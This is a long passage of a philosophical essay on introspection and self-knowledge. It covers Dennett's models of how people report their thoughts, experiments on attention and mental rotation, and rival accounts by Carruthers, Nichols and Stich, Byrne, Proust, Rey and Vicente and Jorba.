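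A related objection is that it is circular to explain the intentional stance as forming beliefs about someone's beliefs if we can understand beliefs only as what the stance reveals. Pointing out that believers need only be interpretable doesn't help. It would help to describe what people do when they take the stance, such as when they say that someone "thinks" or "wants" something and what they then expect of that person. Sellars's story about Jones is a start on such a description.

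*Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) argues that Dennett's way of attributing rationality is circular too, and that his appeal to evolution fails to prevent an infinite regress. Evolution doesn't explain what it is to be rational. But natural selection doesn't require an interpreter, so it can at least explain how interpretable creatures arose before there were any interpreters.

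### A press secretary for the brain

In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978), Dennett proposed a model of how people report their experiences and thoughts. He began by distinguishing two kinds of access to information in a computer. One part of a program has computational access to another part's results if it can use them in its own calculations. The programmer has public access only to what the program prints, and somebody has to design a print-out routine and connect it to the right information. Dennett compared this with the US government when Henry Kissinger was secretary of state and Ron Nessen was press secretary. Kissinger knew many things that the public couldn't learn from Nessen, because nobody had told Nessen.

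People can speak, so they have something like a computer's print-out routine. In Dennett's model, a component called PR turns instructions into speech or writing. An executive component, Control, directs attention and sends PR its instructions. M, a short-term buffer memory, sits between them. Perception sends M the results of many levels of analysis, from patches of colour to the presence of a table and chair. M also receives results from a problem-solving component and, from Control, a partial record of its goals, plans and beliefs.

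Introspection then works as follows:

1. Control starts its introspection routine.
2. It sends a question to M.
3. If an answer comes back, Control assesses it. It may censor the answer, interpret it in the light of other information, draw inferences from it or pass it on unchanged.
4. Control orders PR to say something.
5. PR settles the grammar, the words and the sounds, and finally the movements of the mouth.

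Suppose the woman is still waiting at the stop when her friend asks why she isn't walking. M may contain only that it was twenty to six and that the walk takes half an hour. Control infers that she would have arrived at ten past six, retrieves the closing time from long-term memory, and has PR say that the pharmacy would have been shut. The friend hears a complete argument, though only two parts of it were in M. The woman has been honest, but her sentence doesn't show which parts Control added when her friend asked.

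PR may also fail to find words for what Control instructs it to say. Control can then redirect perception, which may change what enters M. Dennett suggested that this is how learning the vocabulary of wine tasting helps people taste differences they had missed. If PR still can't find suitable words, Control can have it report that the experience is indescribable.

No component of the model observes the others with an inner eye. Dennett thought that people believe they have an inner eye because they find themselves wanting to say things about what is going on in them, and then form a theory of how they are able to. He compared this with David Hume's account of causation, in which we don't see one billiard ball make another move. We have learned to expect the movement, and we mistake that expectation for something we see between the balls. Dennett proposed that the urge to report likewise comes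 first, and leads us to think we have observed something.

The model also explains why people feel so sure of their reports. They check their words against what they meant to say, and if the two match, no other error seems possible. But information may fade in M or change on its way to PR, so a person can say exactly what she meant and still be mistaken about her experience. In 1969 Dennett had defended a limited kind of infallibility about one's own awareness, but by 1978 he thought he had explained only why people, especially philosophers, believe in it.

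Control is the model's weak point. It has to send M the right queries, find relevant information in long-term memory and organise many goals at once, and Dennett admitted that no AI researcher of the time had any idea how to build it. He also worried that theorists might make progress on the simple jobs only by leaving the rest to an almost godlike executive, which would bring back the old problem of a calculator inside the calculator. The model therefore explains how a report could differ from the processing behind it much better than it explains the processing itself.

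### Two sentences at once

An experiment that James Lackner and Merrill Garrett published in 1973 fits the model well. People wore headphones that played a different recording in each ear, and the researchers told them to attend to only one. People in such experiments can usually report very accurately what they heard in the attended ear, but they can say little more about the other than that there was a voice, and perhaps whether it was a man's or a woman's.

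Lackner and Garrett asked people to attend to one ear, in which they played ambiguous sentences such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack". This could mean that he extinguished the lantern or that he set it outside. At the same time, one group heard a sentence in the other ear that favoured one reading, such as "He extinguished the lantern", while a control group heard something neutral or irrelevant. The first group couldn't report the extra sentence, but they chose the reading it suggested more often than the control group did.

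The psychologist Donald Broadbent had proposed that the brain filters out unattended speech before working out what it means. If so, the extra sentence could not have affected how people understood the ambiguous one. Dennett concluded that their brains had analysed the extra sentence's meaning and used the result, but had sent M only cruder information, such as that there was a voice. He drew the general lesson that failing to notice a process through introspection is never reliable evidence that it didn't take place.

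People may instead have understood the extra sentence for a moment and forgotten it before anyone asked. In the model, its meaning would then have entered M and faded before PR could use it. Questioning people sooner might help distinguish these cases, but in both, people's reports leave out something that affected their interpretation. The woman's explanation could be incomplete in the same way. If a radio in the next room had been forecasting heavy rain while she looked at the clock, the forecast might have helped lead her to take the bus, even though she would sincerely deny having heard it.

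### Results without processes

The American psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that many people can think a thought in dactylic hexameter, the metre of Homer, when asked, but have no idea how they do it. He concluded that "no activity of the mind is ever conscious", which Dennett took to mean that we have conscious access to the results of mental processes but not to the processes themselves. Jokes also come to us without our knowing how, as Ryle had noted, and so does the sudden feeling that someone is looking over one's shoulder.

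Dennett went further and claimed that all our immediate self-knowledge consists of thoughts that arrive this way, which he called "thinkings that *p*". A feeling that someone is behind us seems odd only because we can't follow it up. When we see a page in front of us, the thought that there is a page arrives just as mysteriously, but many related thoughts come with it, and we know that our eyes caused it.

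In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* (2015), Dennett described a test taken by Ned Block, the inventor of the conversation machine. Words and non-words flashed up to the left or right of a point on a screen. Most people are faster and more accurate with those on the right, because the left half of the brain processes most language. Block was too, and he remarked that the words on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether they were hard to read because they were blurry or looked blurry because they were hard to read. Block agreed that he couldn't tell by introspection. Dennett thought it highly likely that the difficulty came first, since otherwise there would have to be something wrong with the left half of each of Block's lenses.

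Block knew how the words looked to him and that he found them difficult, but he didn't know which explained the other. Similarly, the woman may know that she thought about the closing time and decided to take the bus, without knowing whether the thought led to the decision.

People can often report their reasoning well even if they have access only to results and not to the processes that produce them, because most reasoning has intermediate results. When the woman adds thirty minutes to twenty to six, she may notice that the minutes come to seventy, then that this is an hour and ten minutes, and then that she would arrive at ten past. If each of these reaches M, she can describe the order of her steps quite well, though she can't say how she got from one to the next. Similarly, someone who reports every move in a chess game gives a good account of the game, even if he can't explain how the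 players thought of their moves.

Dennett also denied that people can observe what form their thoughts take. In the 1970s, psychologists were debating whether the brain stores information in something like sentences or images. Dennett deliberately left this question open for the contents of M, and wrote that we have "no direct personal access to the structure of contentful events within us". A person can report what M contains (the content) but not how M encodes it (the vehicle).

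### Turning a shape in the mind

Mental images seem to be the obvious counterexample. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published an experiment in which eight adults looked at 1,600 pairs of line drawings of objects made of cubes and decided, as quickly as they could, whether both drawings in each pair showed the same object from different angles. People usually say they do this by rotating one of the objects in their mind's eye.

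Their response times agreed with this description. When the objects had the same orientation, people took about a second to recognise that they were the same. The time increased linearly with the angle between the objects, to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the page, so people can't just have been turning a flat copy of the drawing. Dennett reported a speed of 62.6 degrees per second for Shepard himself. At that speed, turning a shape through 100 degrees takes 1.6 seconds.

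Dennett denied that people are directly aware of a rotating image. He asked readers to try the task and pay closer attention. He predicted that they would find the image flicking through a series of positions, and would be unable to speed it up or slow it down gradually. If they looked further, he thought, they would find that each position was a judgement about how the object would look if it had turned that far. A row of lamps flashing one after another looks like a single moving light, although nothing moves. Dennett suggested that a series of judgements in the right order could similarly convince someone that something had rotated in her mind. He accepted that something might really be rotating behind the judgements, but thought we could only infer this.

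The series of judgements doesn't by itself explain the times. If the woman can judge how an object would look after turning 10 degrees, Dennett needs to explain why she can't judge straight away how it would look after turning 100. He could answer that each judgement covers only a small angle, so that ten steps of 10 degrees at 0.16 seconds each would give the right total. But he would then need to explain why the steps are so small and regular, whereas a continuous rotation would have to pass through every angle in between.

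Dennett was also using introspection to argue against introspective reports. Another reader might look just as closely and find that the image turns smoothly. Dennett acknowledged the irony, since similar disputes had discredited the psychologists who relied on introspection in the early twentieth century.

Later experiments provided better evidence. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lynn Cooper measured how fast each participant could imagine a shape turning, then asked them to imagine one turning on a blank screen. At some point a test shape appeared, and they had to say whether it was the original or its mirror image. They answered fastest when it appeared at the angle the imagined shape should have reached by then, even if they had never seen it at that angle. In 1989, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded cells in the motor cortex of a monkey that had learned to move a handle at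 90 degrees to the direction of a light. Before the monkey moved, the direction indicated by the cells' combined activity turned gradually from the light toward the planned movement.

These findings make large jumps between positions unlikely, so people who say they turn the shape are describing something about the process correctly. The findings also support Dennett's distinction between what people can report and how the brain encodes it, because the direction represented by the monkey's brain cells rotated while the cells themselves stayed still. Researchers established that mental rotation passes through intermediate angles by measuring response times and recording cell activity. Nobody could have established this by attending closely to a mental image.

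### How many beans?

People's words may also make their thoughts seem more precise than they were. Dennett illustrated this with a joke about a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer had no number in mind, but if pressed he might say "two hundred", and anyone who heard him would have excellent evidence that he wanted exactly two hundred beans. Dennett added that people who declare such a desire then have an interest in satisfying it, because they want to live up to what they said, so the customer might even complain if he got 150.

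The same thing happens with beliefs. The woman's sense that the pharmacy was too far away becomes "half an hour" when she talks to her friend. If her friend replies that it takes only twenty minutes, she has to defend the figure or withdraw it. She may also remember the figure and rely on it the next time she plans the trip. Putting the belief into words has changed it, so a report that was inaccurate about her earlier thinking may be accurate about what she thinks from then on.

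Dennett called such a commitment an opinion. To have an opinion is roughly to bet that a particular sentence is true, whereas we attribute beliefs to someone based on everything they do. Most of these beliefs never take the form of a sentence. As an example, Dennett supposed for the sake of argument that the Greek philosopher Democritus's whole theory of physics was false. Democritus would then have had many false opinions, but also a vast number of true everyday beliefs, such as beliefs about where his home was, how to choose sandals and what he could see.

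The distinction helps explain people who don't act on what they say. Suppose the woman has read that the pharmacy now stays open until seven. She would bet that the sentence is true if asked, yet every week she hurries to get there before six. We could say that in her opinion it shuts at seven, but the belief that predicts her behaviour is still that it shuts at six. If asked to introspect, she would probably report the opinion.

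Dennett's account also explains why beliefs can look like stored sentences. When people want an example of a belief, they put one into words and so end up examining an opinion. Dennett accepted that language users often come to believe that a particular sentence is true, but he regarded this as a special case and a poor model for other beliefs. This undermines the argument that thoughts must be sentences in the head because they seem that way. The arguments for a language of thought from systematicity and from experiments with animals and infants are unaffected, because they don't rely on how thinking seems.

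### From the theatre to the desktop

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that many processes in the brain work at once on what O'Grady describes as "multiple drafts" of what a person might be said to think or feel. These drafts compete as she tries to put her thoughts into words, for herself as much as for anyone else, and none of them is the official one. Dennett was attacking the idea of a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner witness to watch.

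One of his examples was an illusion called colour phi. A red disc flashes on the left of a screen, and then a green disc flashes on the right. If the timing is right, people see a single disc move across and turn green halfway. Their brains had no information about the second colour until the green disc appeared, so they must have filled in the change afterwards. To explain how people can experience the change as happening earlier, Dennett compared it with the sentence "Tom arrived at the party after Bill did". We hear about Tom first but learn that Bill arrived first. Similarly, the brain can represent the colour change as happening before the green flash, even though it produces that representation afterwards.

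This bears on whether people report the steps of their reasoning in the right order. The woman may clearly remember doing the sum and then choosing the bus. If Dennett is right, her brain could have made the decision first and represented the sum as coming before it. Colour phi takes only a fraction of a second, so it is weak evidence that people get the order wrong over a minute of reasoning. But it shows that we can't infer the order of events in the brain directly from the order in which they seem to happen.

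The multiple drafts model also replaced part of the 1978 model, in which an experience began when information entered M by a normal route. Dennett later denied that an experience begins at a specific moment, and thought that a draft counts as conscious only in retrospect. On this view, there may be no answer to whether the people in Lackner and Garrett's experiment briefly heard the second sentence and forgot it or never consciously heard it.

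In the 2015 paper, Dennett described people's awareness of their own minds as the brain's "user-illusion for itself". A computer's desktop shows folders that people can open and drag without needing to know how the machine works. Dennett thought the brain simplifies its own activity in a similar way, partly because its subsystems have to communicate with one another. He was more interested in another reason, which is that other people need access to what we are thinking.

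Dennett drew an analogy with Yélî Dnye, the language of about three thousand people on Rossel Island in the Pacific. It has ninety distinct speech sounds and thousands of verb forms, and hardly any adult who moves to the island ever learns it. The linguist Stephen Levinson suggested that it became so complicated because its speakers rarely had to talk to outsiders. Languages become simpler when strangers need to learn them. Dennett speculated that the way we describe our minds became simpler for the same reason. If so, the woman thinks of herself as having beliefs and desires partly because her neighbour can understand her in those terms. This would explain why people apply the intentional stance to themselves so naturally. Both Levinson and Dennett presented their ideas only as plausible guesses.

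In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett wrote that our access to our own thinking is "really no better than our access to our digestive processes". In both cases we are aware of some results but not of what produces them. In 2009, he and Bryce Huebner had agreed with Peter Carruthers that people interpret their own inner speech much as they interpret what others say. For the same reason, Dennett recommended heterophenomenology, his method of treating people's reports of their experience as evidence of what they believe about it.

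The comparison with digestion is too strong if it covers what people think as well as how they think it. Someone who has eaten lunch may feel full but can't tell how much of the sandwich has reached the intestine. But when the woman says she is thinking about the pharmacy, she is nearly always right. Vicente and Jorba (2018), in *How Far Does the User-Illusion Go?*, argue that there is no illusion about the content of thoughts. Dennett's own comparison with a computer desktop allows for this. A folder on the screen doesn't resemble anything inside the computer, but if it shows three files, there are three files to open. Dennett insisted that the things in a user illusion are versions of real patterns, not mere fictions.

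The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that consciousness can't be an illusion, because every illusion is a conscious experience. He accused Dennett of denying something glaringly obvious, that we are immediately aware of colours, flavours and sounds. But Nagel agreed that our abilities depend on much more than we can observe in ourselves. One can therefore reject Dennett's account of the experience of red and still accept that the experience of reasoning doesn't reveal how the brain reasons.

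A user illusion seems to need a user, but Dennett denied that there is one inside the brain. Some people who work on AI safety have proposed that one part of the mind takes the intentional stance toward the whole mind, using much the same model of an agent that it uses for other people. No system can easily contain a complete model of itself, so it would make sense to use a rough one made up of beliefs and goals. They add that a thought is external to the part of the mind that observes it, and conclude that the beliefs we find in ourselves are not fundamentally different from those we attribute to others.

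This goes beyond Dennett's argument that people can't avoid the stance, which was about whole persons, and confirming it would take evidence about the brain. It need not restart the regress, because a part can model the whole without having beliefs of its own. A phone estimates how long its battery will last from a simple model of its recent use, and we needn't suppose it understands what a battery is. The woman may still know her own mind better than her neighbour does, because the part that models her might receive information from something like M, such as that she has just thought of the closing time, which the neighbour could only guess.

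## Rival accounts of how people know what they think

Suppose someone at the bus stop asks the woman what time she thinks the pharmacy shuts, and she immediately says "six". The neighbour could have given the same answer for her, but only by considering what the woman had seen and been told. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how the woman reached her answer. Some think she has a source of information about her beliefs that nobody else has. Others think she does what the neighbour does, but with more evidence. The accounts predict different mistakes, so it should be possible to test them.

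### Copying a belief

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave one of the simplest accounts in their book *Mindreading* (2003). They pictured a person's beliefs as the contents of a "belief box", their label for whatever makes a representation work as a belief rather than, say, a desire. In their account, a monitoring mechanism copies a representation from the box, such as THE PHARMACY SHUTS AT SIX, adds I BELIEVE THAT to the front of the copy, and puts the result back in the box. The person now has a second belief, about the first, and can put it into words.

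The mechanism needs no evidence about her behaviour and no theory of how minds work. If it exists, mistakes about one's own current beliefs should be rare and come from damage or a momentary fault. A person should also be able to lose the mechanism and still understand other people perfectly well, or keep it and lose the ability to understand them.

In Nichols and Stich's account, the mechanism only detects a person's own mental states. To explain or predict those states, she would have to use the same knowledge of psychology that she applies to everyone else. Experiments in which people misstate their reasons therefore don't count against the account, because it doesn't imply that people will get their reasons right.

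A more serious worry is that the mechanism may have nothing to copy. If human memory works like Network A, which stored no proposition separately, the woman has no separately stored belief about the closing time for the mechanism to copy. Nichols and Stich could answer that the mechanism copies only currently active beliefs, which may be easier to tell apart than stored ones. But then the brain has to turn stored information into a distinct thought before the mechanism can copy it, and that step might change the content, as when "too far" becomes "half an hour".

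### Thinking about the pharmacy

Another possibility is that the woman never examines her mind. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans considered how people answer when asked whether they think there will be a third world war. He argued that they think about armies and governments, not themselves, just as they would if asked whether there will be one.

Alex Byrne turned this into a rule in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018): if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. The woman can apply the rule only if she believes that the pharmacy shuts at six, so her conclusion that she believes it will be true even if the pharmacy has started staying open until seven. The rule still looks like a bad inference, because the pharmacy shuts at six whether or not she has ever heard of it, and its closing time is therefore no evidence about her beliefs.

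The rule takes the woman from what she knows about the world to a belief about herself that is almost certain to be correct. But if she has never considered whether the pharmacy opens on Sundays, the question may lead her to work out that it probably doesn't, and to report a belief she didn't have a minute earlier. The rule also misses beliefs that someone acts on but would not endorse. In Dennett's terms, it identifies her opinion that the pharmacy shuts at seven, but not the belief that explains why she still hurries to get there before six.

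The method also does not help with passing thoughts. Someone can think about the pharmacy without coming to any view about it, and no fact about the pharmacy would show that she had thought about it. For these cases, Byrne proposed a different rule, on which people conclude that they are thinking about something because an inner voice seems to speak about it. This brings him closer to a much less flattering account of self-knowledge, in which inner speech is one clue among several.

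### Reading one's own mind like anyone else's

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argued that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the capacity they use to read other minds. He holds that the brain makes sensory information available to many of its systems at once, including the mindreading system, which interprets people. This information includes sights, sounds, inner speech, mental images, bodily feelings and the person's own movements, but not beliefs or decisions themselves. The mindreading system has to infer those, using unspoken principles such as that seeing leads to knowing and that choices reflect preferences. The result is a judgement such as "I've decided to take the bus".

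Suppose the woman says "half an hour!" to herself while looking at the clock and reaching for her coat. An observer who could hear this would conclude that she thinks she is too late to walk. According to Carruthers, part of her brain draws the same conclusion, and this is how she comes to know what she thinks. He expects the brain to usually interpret such fragments correctly, because the concepts that produced them are still active when it does so. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he pointed out that people who have been talking about money automatically take "bank" to mean a financial institution.

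Carruthers also had to explain why none of this feels like interpretation. He suggested that the mindreading system works on the assumption that everyone, including oneself, has direct access to their own mind, so the possibility of a mistake never comes up. He looked for exceptions to this assumption in Western philosophy, and asked experts on ancient China and India. Many traditions had produced sceptics about the physical world, but he found none with sceptics about knowledge of one's own mind. One commentator, Murphy, replied that ordinary people do ask each other "Is that what you really believe?" Carruthers took this to be a question about sincerity, meaning "Or are you just saying that?"

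His main prediction is that people will be wrong about their own attitudes whenever they have cues that would mislead them about somebody else's. He sees strong evidence for this in the many experiments where people confabulate, giving sincere but false accounts of their attitudes. Other accounts can allow for such mistakes, but he thinks only his predicts when they will occur.

Murphy objected that other systems also help people report their beliefs. Carruthers agreed but answered that a report is an action, not a piece of knowledge. If the woman knows what she believes before she says "six", someone must explain how she came to know it. If she knows only after hearing herself say it, aloud or in her head, she has interpreted her own words. But this argument doesn't rule out Byrne's rule, which explains how she could know beforehand without accessing her beliefs or interpreting her behaviour.

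### Children, autism and schizophrenia

If people use the same ability to work out their own thoughts and other people's, children should learn to do both at about the same age. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet tube that turned out to contain pencils. When asked what they had thought was in the tube before it was opened, many three-year-olds said "pencils". They also tended to say that another child who had not looked inside would think it held pencils. Older children did better on both questions. In a 2001 meta-analysis of 178 studies, Henry Wellman and colleagues found that children were about equally good at answering questions about their own false beliefs and other people's.

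Gopnik concluded in 1993 that children gradually develop a theory of the mind and apply it to themselves as well as to others. They use it to infer beliefs from what they experience and observe. Until they understand that beliefs can be false, they should therefore make the same mistake about their own beliefs as about other people's. Gopnik argued that people feel they have direct access to their own thoughts because they have become expert at applying the theory. A strong chess player similarly seems to see at a glance that a king is in danger, but only after years of learning. Carruthers differs from Gopnik mainly in thinking that much of the mindreading capacity is innate.

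The tube experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the children had to report a belief they had just given up. Nichols and Stich's mechanism copies current beliefs, so it would have produced the true report "I believe there are pencils in the tube". To recover the earlier belief, children would need to remember it or work it out, and they might well use the same reasoning to work out what another child believes.

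Nichols and Stich also cited studies in which some three-year-olds could say whether they themselves knew what was in a box, but not whether somebody else knew. Carruthers answered that a child can do this by checking whether she can say what is in the box. That is very close to Evans's method, and it shows how hard it is to find a question that only introspection could answer. Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, judged it too early to rule out that knowing one's own mind and knowing other people's are separable in development or in clinical cases.

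Many autistic people have difficulty with tests that ask what someone else believes. Nichols and Stich argued that autistic people can still have good access to their own minds, based partly on a study in which three autistic men described their inner experience in some detail. Carruthers replied that the men had some ability to understand other minds, so his account also allows them some ability to describe their own. A study of three people could hardly settle the question. Some autism researchers agree with Carruthers that people use one mechanism to understand both their own minds and others', but think it gets information in a different way when people apply it to themselves. This compromise is harder to refute than either view, since it doesn't require the two abilities to develop or break down together.

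The argument about schizophrenia has a similar form. Some people with the condition feel that someone else is putting thoughts into their heads. Nichols and Stich suggested that this could result from damage to self-monitoring in people who can still understand others. But Carruthers cited research that strongly associates schizophrenia with difficulties in understanding other people. Schizophrenia is therefore not a clear case of one ability failing without the other. This doesn't establish Carruthers's own view either, because schizophrenia affects many abilities and two separate mechanisms might both be impaired.

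### Feelings of confidence

Some of what people know about their own thinking doesn't seem to involve any thought about beliefs. For example, a student feels that a word is on the tip of her tongue, or that she hasn't yet learned a list well enough. Proust (2009), in *Overlooking metacognitive experience*, accepted that people sometimes interpret themselves but argued that Carruthers had not shown that they always need to. Metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, might sometimes rely on such feelings alone.

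Joëlle Proust developed the point in the National Humanities Center discussion by proposing two systems. The first responds to how easily a task is going and produces a feeling that encourages the person to continue or try something else. It needs to represent only the task and the chance of failing at it. The second applies a theory of what makes such tasks easy or hard. People rely more on the first system when they are distracted, in a good mood or not very interested, and more on the second when the task matters to them or someone has warned them that the feeling may be misleading.

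She supported this with an experiment by Asher Koriat and Rakefet Ackerman. People studied pairs of items for as long as they liked and judged how well they would remember each pair. The longer they spent on a pair, the less likely they were to remember it, because the hard pairs took longest. They correctly predicted worse memory for the pairs they had studied longer. People who only watched someone else study assumed instead that more time would mean better memory. None of the learners said afterwards that they had treated a long study time as a bad sign.

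Feelings of ease can also mislead. In work by Norbert Schwarz, people rated their childhood memory as better after recalling six events than after recalling twelve. Recalling twelve is better evidence of a good memory, but it is also harder. An observer who counted the events would have avoided the mistake.

Carruthers accepted that people use such feelings but denied that the feelings are about thoughts. He said that they become self-knowledge in his sense only when the mindreading system interprets them as, for instance, confidence. He argued that the learners' mindreading systems had been able to learn from experience how study time relates to memory, while the observers' had not. The learners wouldn't have noticed themselves using what they had learned, because people have no general access to how that system works.

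With this reply he keeps his claim about beliefs and decisions but concedes much of Proust's position. People can regulate their thinking without first forming a view about what they think. Such feelings may even carry some information about how a process is going. If the woman feels that the sum is difficult, it is probably taking her some effort. But she couldn't tell from this feeling which step was difficult or how her brain was carrying it out.

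### Lying awake

Georges Rey, another participant in the discussion, thought Carruthers had overlooked the cases that best support introspection. Rey described lying awake when the image of a quarrel with a neighbour came to mind. The same image could have gone with resentment at her remarks, shame or guilt about his own, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary between their properties. It was perfectly clear to him which of these he felt. He had no behaviour to interpret, and a drifting image has no obvious purpose that might help explain it.

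Rey suggested that attitudes carry internal tags that identify them. People could read the tags directly or use them as evidence when interpreting themselves. In either case, they would have nonsensory information about themselves that nobody else could have. Mistakes should occur when something draws attention away from the tags, just as people fail to see things in front of them when concentrating on something else.

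Carruthers answered that Rey had more sensory evidence than he allowed. Even a brief emotion slightly changes the facial muscles, and the brain receives information about these changes. The image might also come with a concept such as WRONG or THREATENING already attached, much as people see a shape in the street as a car. And we often recognise the attitude a friend is expressing over the telephone, though we can't see them and know little about what they are trying to achieve.

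He also compared the tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden, which disappear whenever anyone looks for them. All sides agree that people sometimes interpret themselves without realising it, so he thought a second route to self-knowledge needed independent evidence. That demand is reasonable, but experiments that supply misleading cues are poorly suited to finding such evidence, because they are designed to bring out self-interpretation. The dispute depends on how reliable people are about silent thoughts that they never act on. Rey assumed that they are very reliable. Carruthers replied that nobody has evidence for this, since people forget most of these thoughts and the thoughts leave no other trace.

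Tim Fuller pointed out that people sometimes attribute a belief to the wrong person because they mistake one person for another, but hardly ever make this mistake about themselves. Someone may see a woman holding her stomach, mistake her for a friend and conclude that the friend believes she is hungry. It would be very odd for the observer to conclude that he himself believed he was hungry because he had mistaken someone else for himself. Fuller thought this was some reason to suspect that people know their own beliefs and other people's through different processes, even if both involve interpretation.

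Carruthers replied that such mistakes do happen. A man with schizophrenia may take his own inner speech for the voice of a television presenter giving him orders. He correctly recognises that someone is urging him to do something but misidentifies the speaker. Mistakes like this should otherwise be rare, because inner speech and images can only be one's own. Carruthers also denied that different evidence implies a different faculty. Animals and infants seem to use the same sense of number to estimate how many things they see and how many sounds they hear.

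### Access without an "I"

Dennett had reason to welcome Carruthers's account, since it makes self-knowledge a case of applying the intentional stance to oneself. Huebner and Dennett (2009), in *Banishing "I" and "we" from accounts of metacognition*, called it promising but complained that Carruthers still wrote of first-person access to mental states, as though a higher-level self were already there to receive the information. They invited him to do without such a self.

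The woman's case makes the complaint easiest to understand. "She hears her inner speech and works out what she thinks" sounds as if she stands inside her own head, listening. One could instead write that her speech system produces a representation of a sound, that her mindreading system receives it and produces a representation of a belief, and that her speech system uses the result. Nothing in this version has access to a mind the way a reader has access to a book. The woman as a whole knows what she thinks because these processes have taken place in her.

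It seems Carruthers can accept this correction, since he already attributes the interpreting to a system and not to an inner person. The correction doesn't change which mistakes he should expect, but it raises a question about his exception for perceptions and images, which he thinks people can introspect directly. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argued that the architecture Carruthers describes for reading other minds can also handle these, without special access to any mental state. Some philosophers influenced by Sellars agree that people apply a theory even when they report sensations. On that view, the woman interprets herself both when she reports hearing "half an hour" in her mind and when she says what she meant by it.

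### Predicting the meaning of a sentence

Vicente and Jorba used the psychology of speech to argue against this approach. They disputed Dennett's view that a person's access to her own experience "does not differ much from the access another person can have" once she has described it, though they did not dispute his claim that the brain's processes are hidden from us. In their example, someone reports having told herself "I wish I could be flying now to Hawaii", and a friend asks whether she really said the "I". The question helps, but only she can answer it, by thinking back and realising that she had only said "Wish I could".

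They then argued that people have even better access to what their inner speech means. The argument begins with ordinary speech. A speaker first forms a rough intention to express something. Her brain turns this into a meaning and a grammatical structure, then into a sequence of speech sounds, and finally into instructions to the muscles. As it issues the instructions, it also predicts the result, so that it can detect a slip by comparing the prediction with the actual result. This account applies a general theory of movement that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century.

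Many researchers think inner speech occurs when the brain prepares a sentence but blocks the instructions to the muscles at the last moment. By then, the brain has already predicted how the sentence would sound, and this prediction becomes conscious as an inner voice.

Vicente and Jorba next draw on work by the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod and their colleagues, who argue that the brain predicts the meaning and grammar of a sentence as well as its sound. When speakers choose a word with the wrong meaning, they can correct themselves within about 300 milliseconds. This seems too quick for them to have heard and understood their own words, so they must have compared the meaning they intended with the predicted meaning of what they were about to say.

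If so, the predicted meaning of an inner sentence could become conscious along with its predicted sound, without the person having to interpret the sound first. Vicente and Jorba saw no reason why only the sound should become conscious, unless one already assumes that people can experience only sensory states. They also thought their proposal fit the experience better, since people usually seem to think in words rather than overhear words and then understand them.

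The same account explains how someone could have a definite thought without words or images. The brain might abandon the sentence earlier, after settling its meaning and grammar but before choosing its sounds. The person could then be conscious of the predicted meaning without hearing an inner voice. Dennett had accepted that wordless thoughts occur and wondered whether people could have them without first learning a language. Vicente and Jorba thought they could not, because such a thought would still have the structure of a sentence in the thinker's own language.

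They concluded that people can know by introspection both the content of a thought and its force, for example whether it is a judgement or a wish. In their view, introspection does not reveal the brain process involved or how brain states represent anything.

### What the prediction could get right

The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to consciousness. Quick corrections are good evidence that the brain checks the meaning of words before the person hears them, but they don't show that the person is aware of the predicted meaning. Someone who catches her balance isn't aware of the prediction that helped her do it. Carruthers can accept that the brain makes such predictions and still hold that only the sound enters experience. He already thinks that the brain attaches a meaning to the sound, though by interpreting the sound afterwards.

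The two accounts should predict different results when people get misleading cues about their own inner speech. Suppose people silently say an ambiguous sentence, such as "he put out the lantern", while meaning that he set it outside, and then hear a hint that favours the other reading. If they understand their inner speech as they would a friend's remark, the hint should sometimes change what they say they meant. If the meaning came with the sentence, the hint should change their answer only if it interferes with their memory. The difference might be hard to detect, because Carruthers also expects the concepts behind the sentence to favour the right reading.

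Even if the argument succeeds, the prediction concerns the meaning of the sentence the brain was preparing, which is not always what the person believed beforehand. When the woman says "half an hour" to herself, she knows exactly what she is saying, but she may be wrong to take this as what she thought when she first looked at the clock. Vicente and Jorba allowed for this by claiming only that people learn what their brain states represent to the extent that inner speech expresses it.

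Their claim about force needs more support than they gave it. A predicted meaning might distinguish "I'll take the bus" from "Shall I take the bus?" But the first sentence could express a firm decision, a guess about what she will do, or an attempt to talk herself into it. Because the sentence means the same in each case, she would need something like Rey's tags to tell which it was, or she would have to interpret herself, as Carruthers supposes.

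Knowing the content would also not help her learn what caused her to act or in what order things happened. The brain makes the prediction when it prepares the sentence, which could be before or after it has chosen the bus. Three inner sentences in a row would reveal only the order in which she prepared them.

The argument is even less help with the format of thinking, where it counts against taking experience at face value. If Vicente and Jorba are right, thoughts seem to have the structure of sentences because the prediction of a sentence becomes conscious. The woman might have judged the distance with something like a map, or with a network that stores no separate propositions. Her speech system would still have turned the result into a sentence, so her experience would have been the same as if she had reasoned in sentences from the start.

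## What people report when they reason, and how the reports become data

So far, we have only assumed that the woman heard "half an hour" in her mind. When psychologists ask real people what goes through their minds as they work something out, they get very different answers. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about how far to trust these reports.

### Thoughts without images

In the first decade of the twentieth century, Oswald Külpe and his colleagues at the University of Würzburg gave one another small mental tasks and asked for a description of what happened between the task and the answer. In Karl Marbe's experiments, people lifted two weights and said which was heavier. They could describe sensations in the hand and sometimes a stray image, but they could not find the judgement itself in their experience. Karl Bühler set much harder questions, some of which took many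 seconds to answer. His participants often said they had known exactly what they were thinking, although no word or picture had come to mind. The group concluded that there are imageless thoughts, experiences made up of neither sensations nor images.

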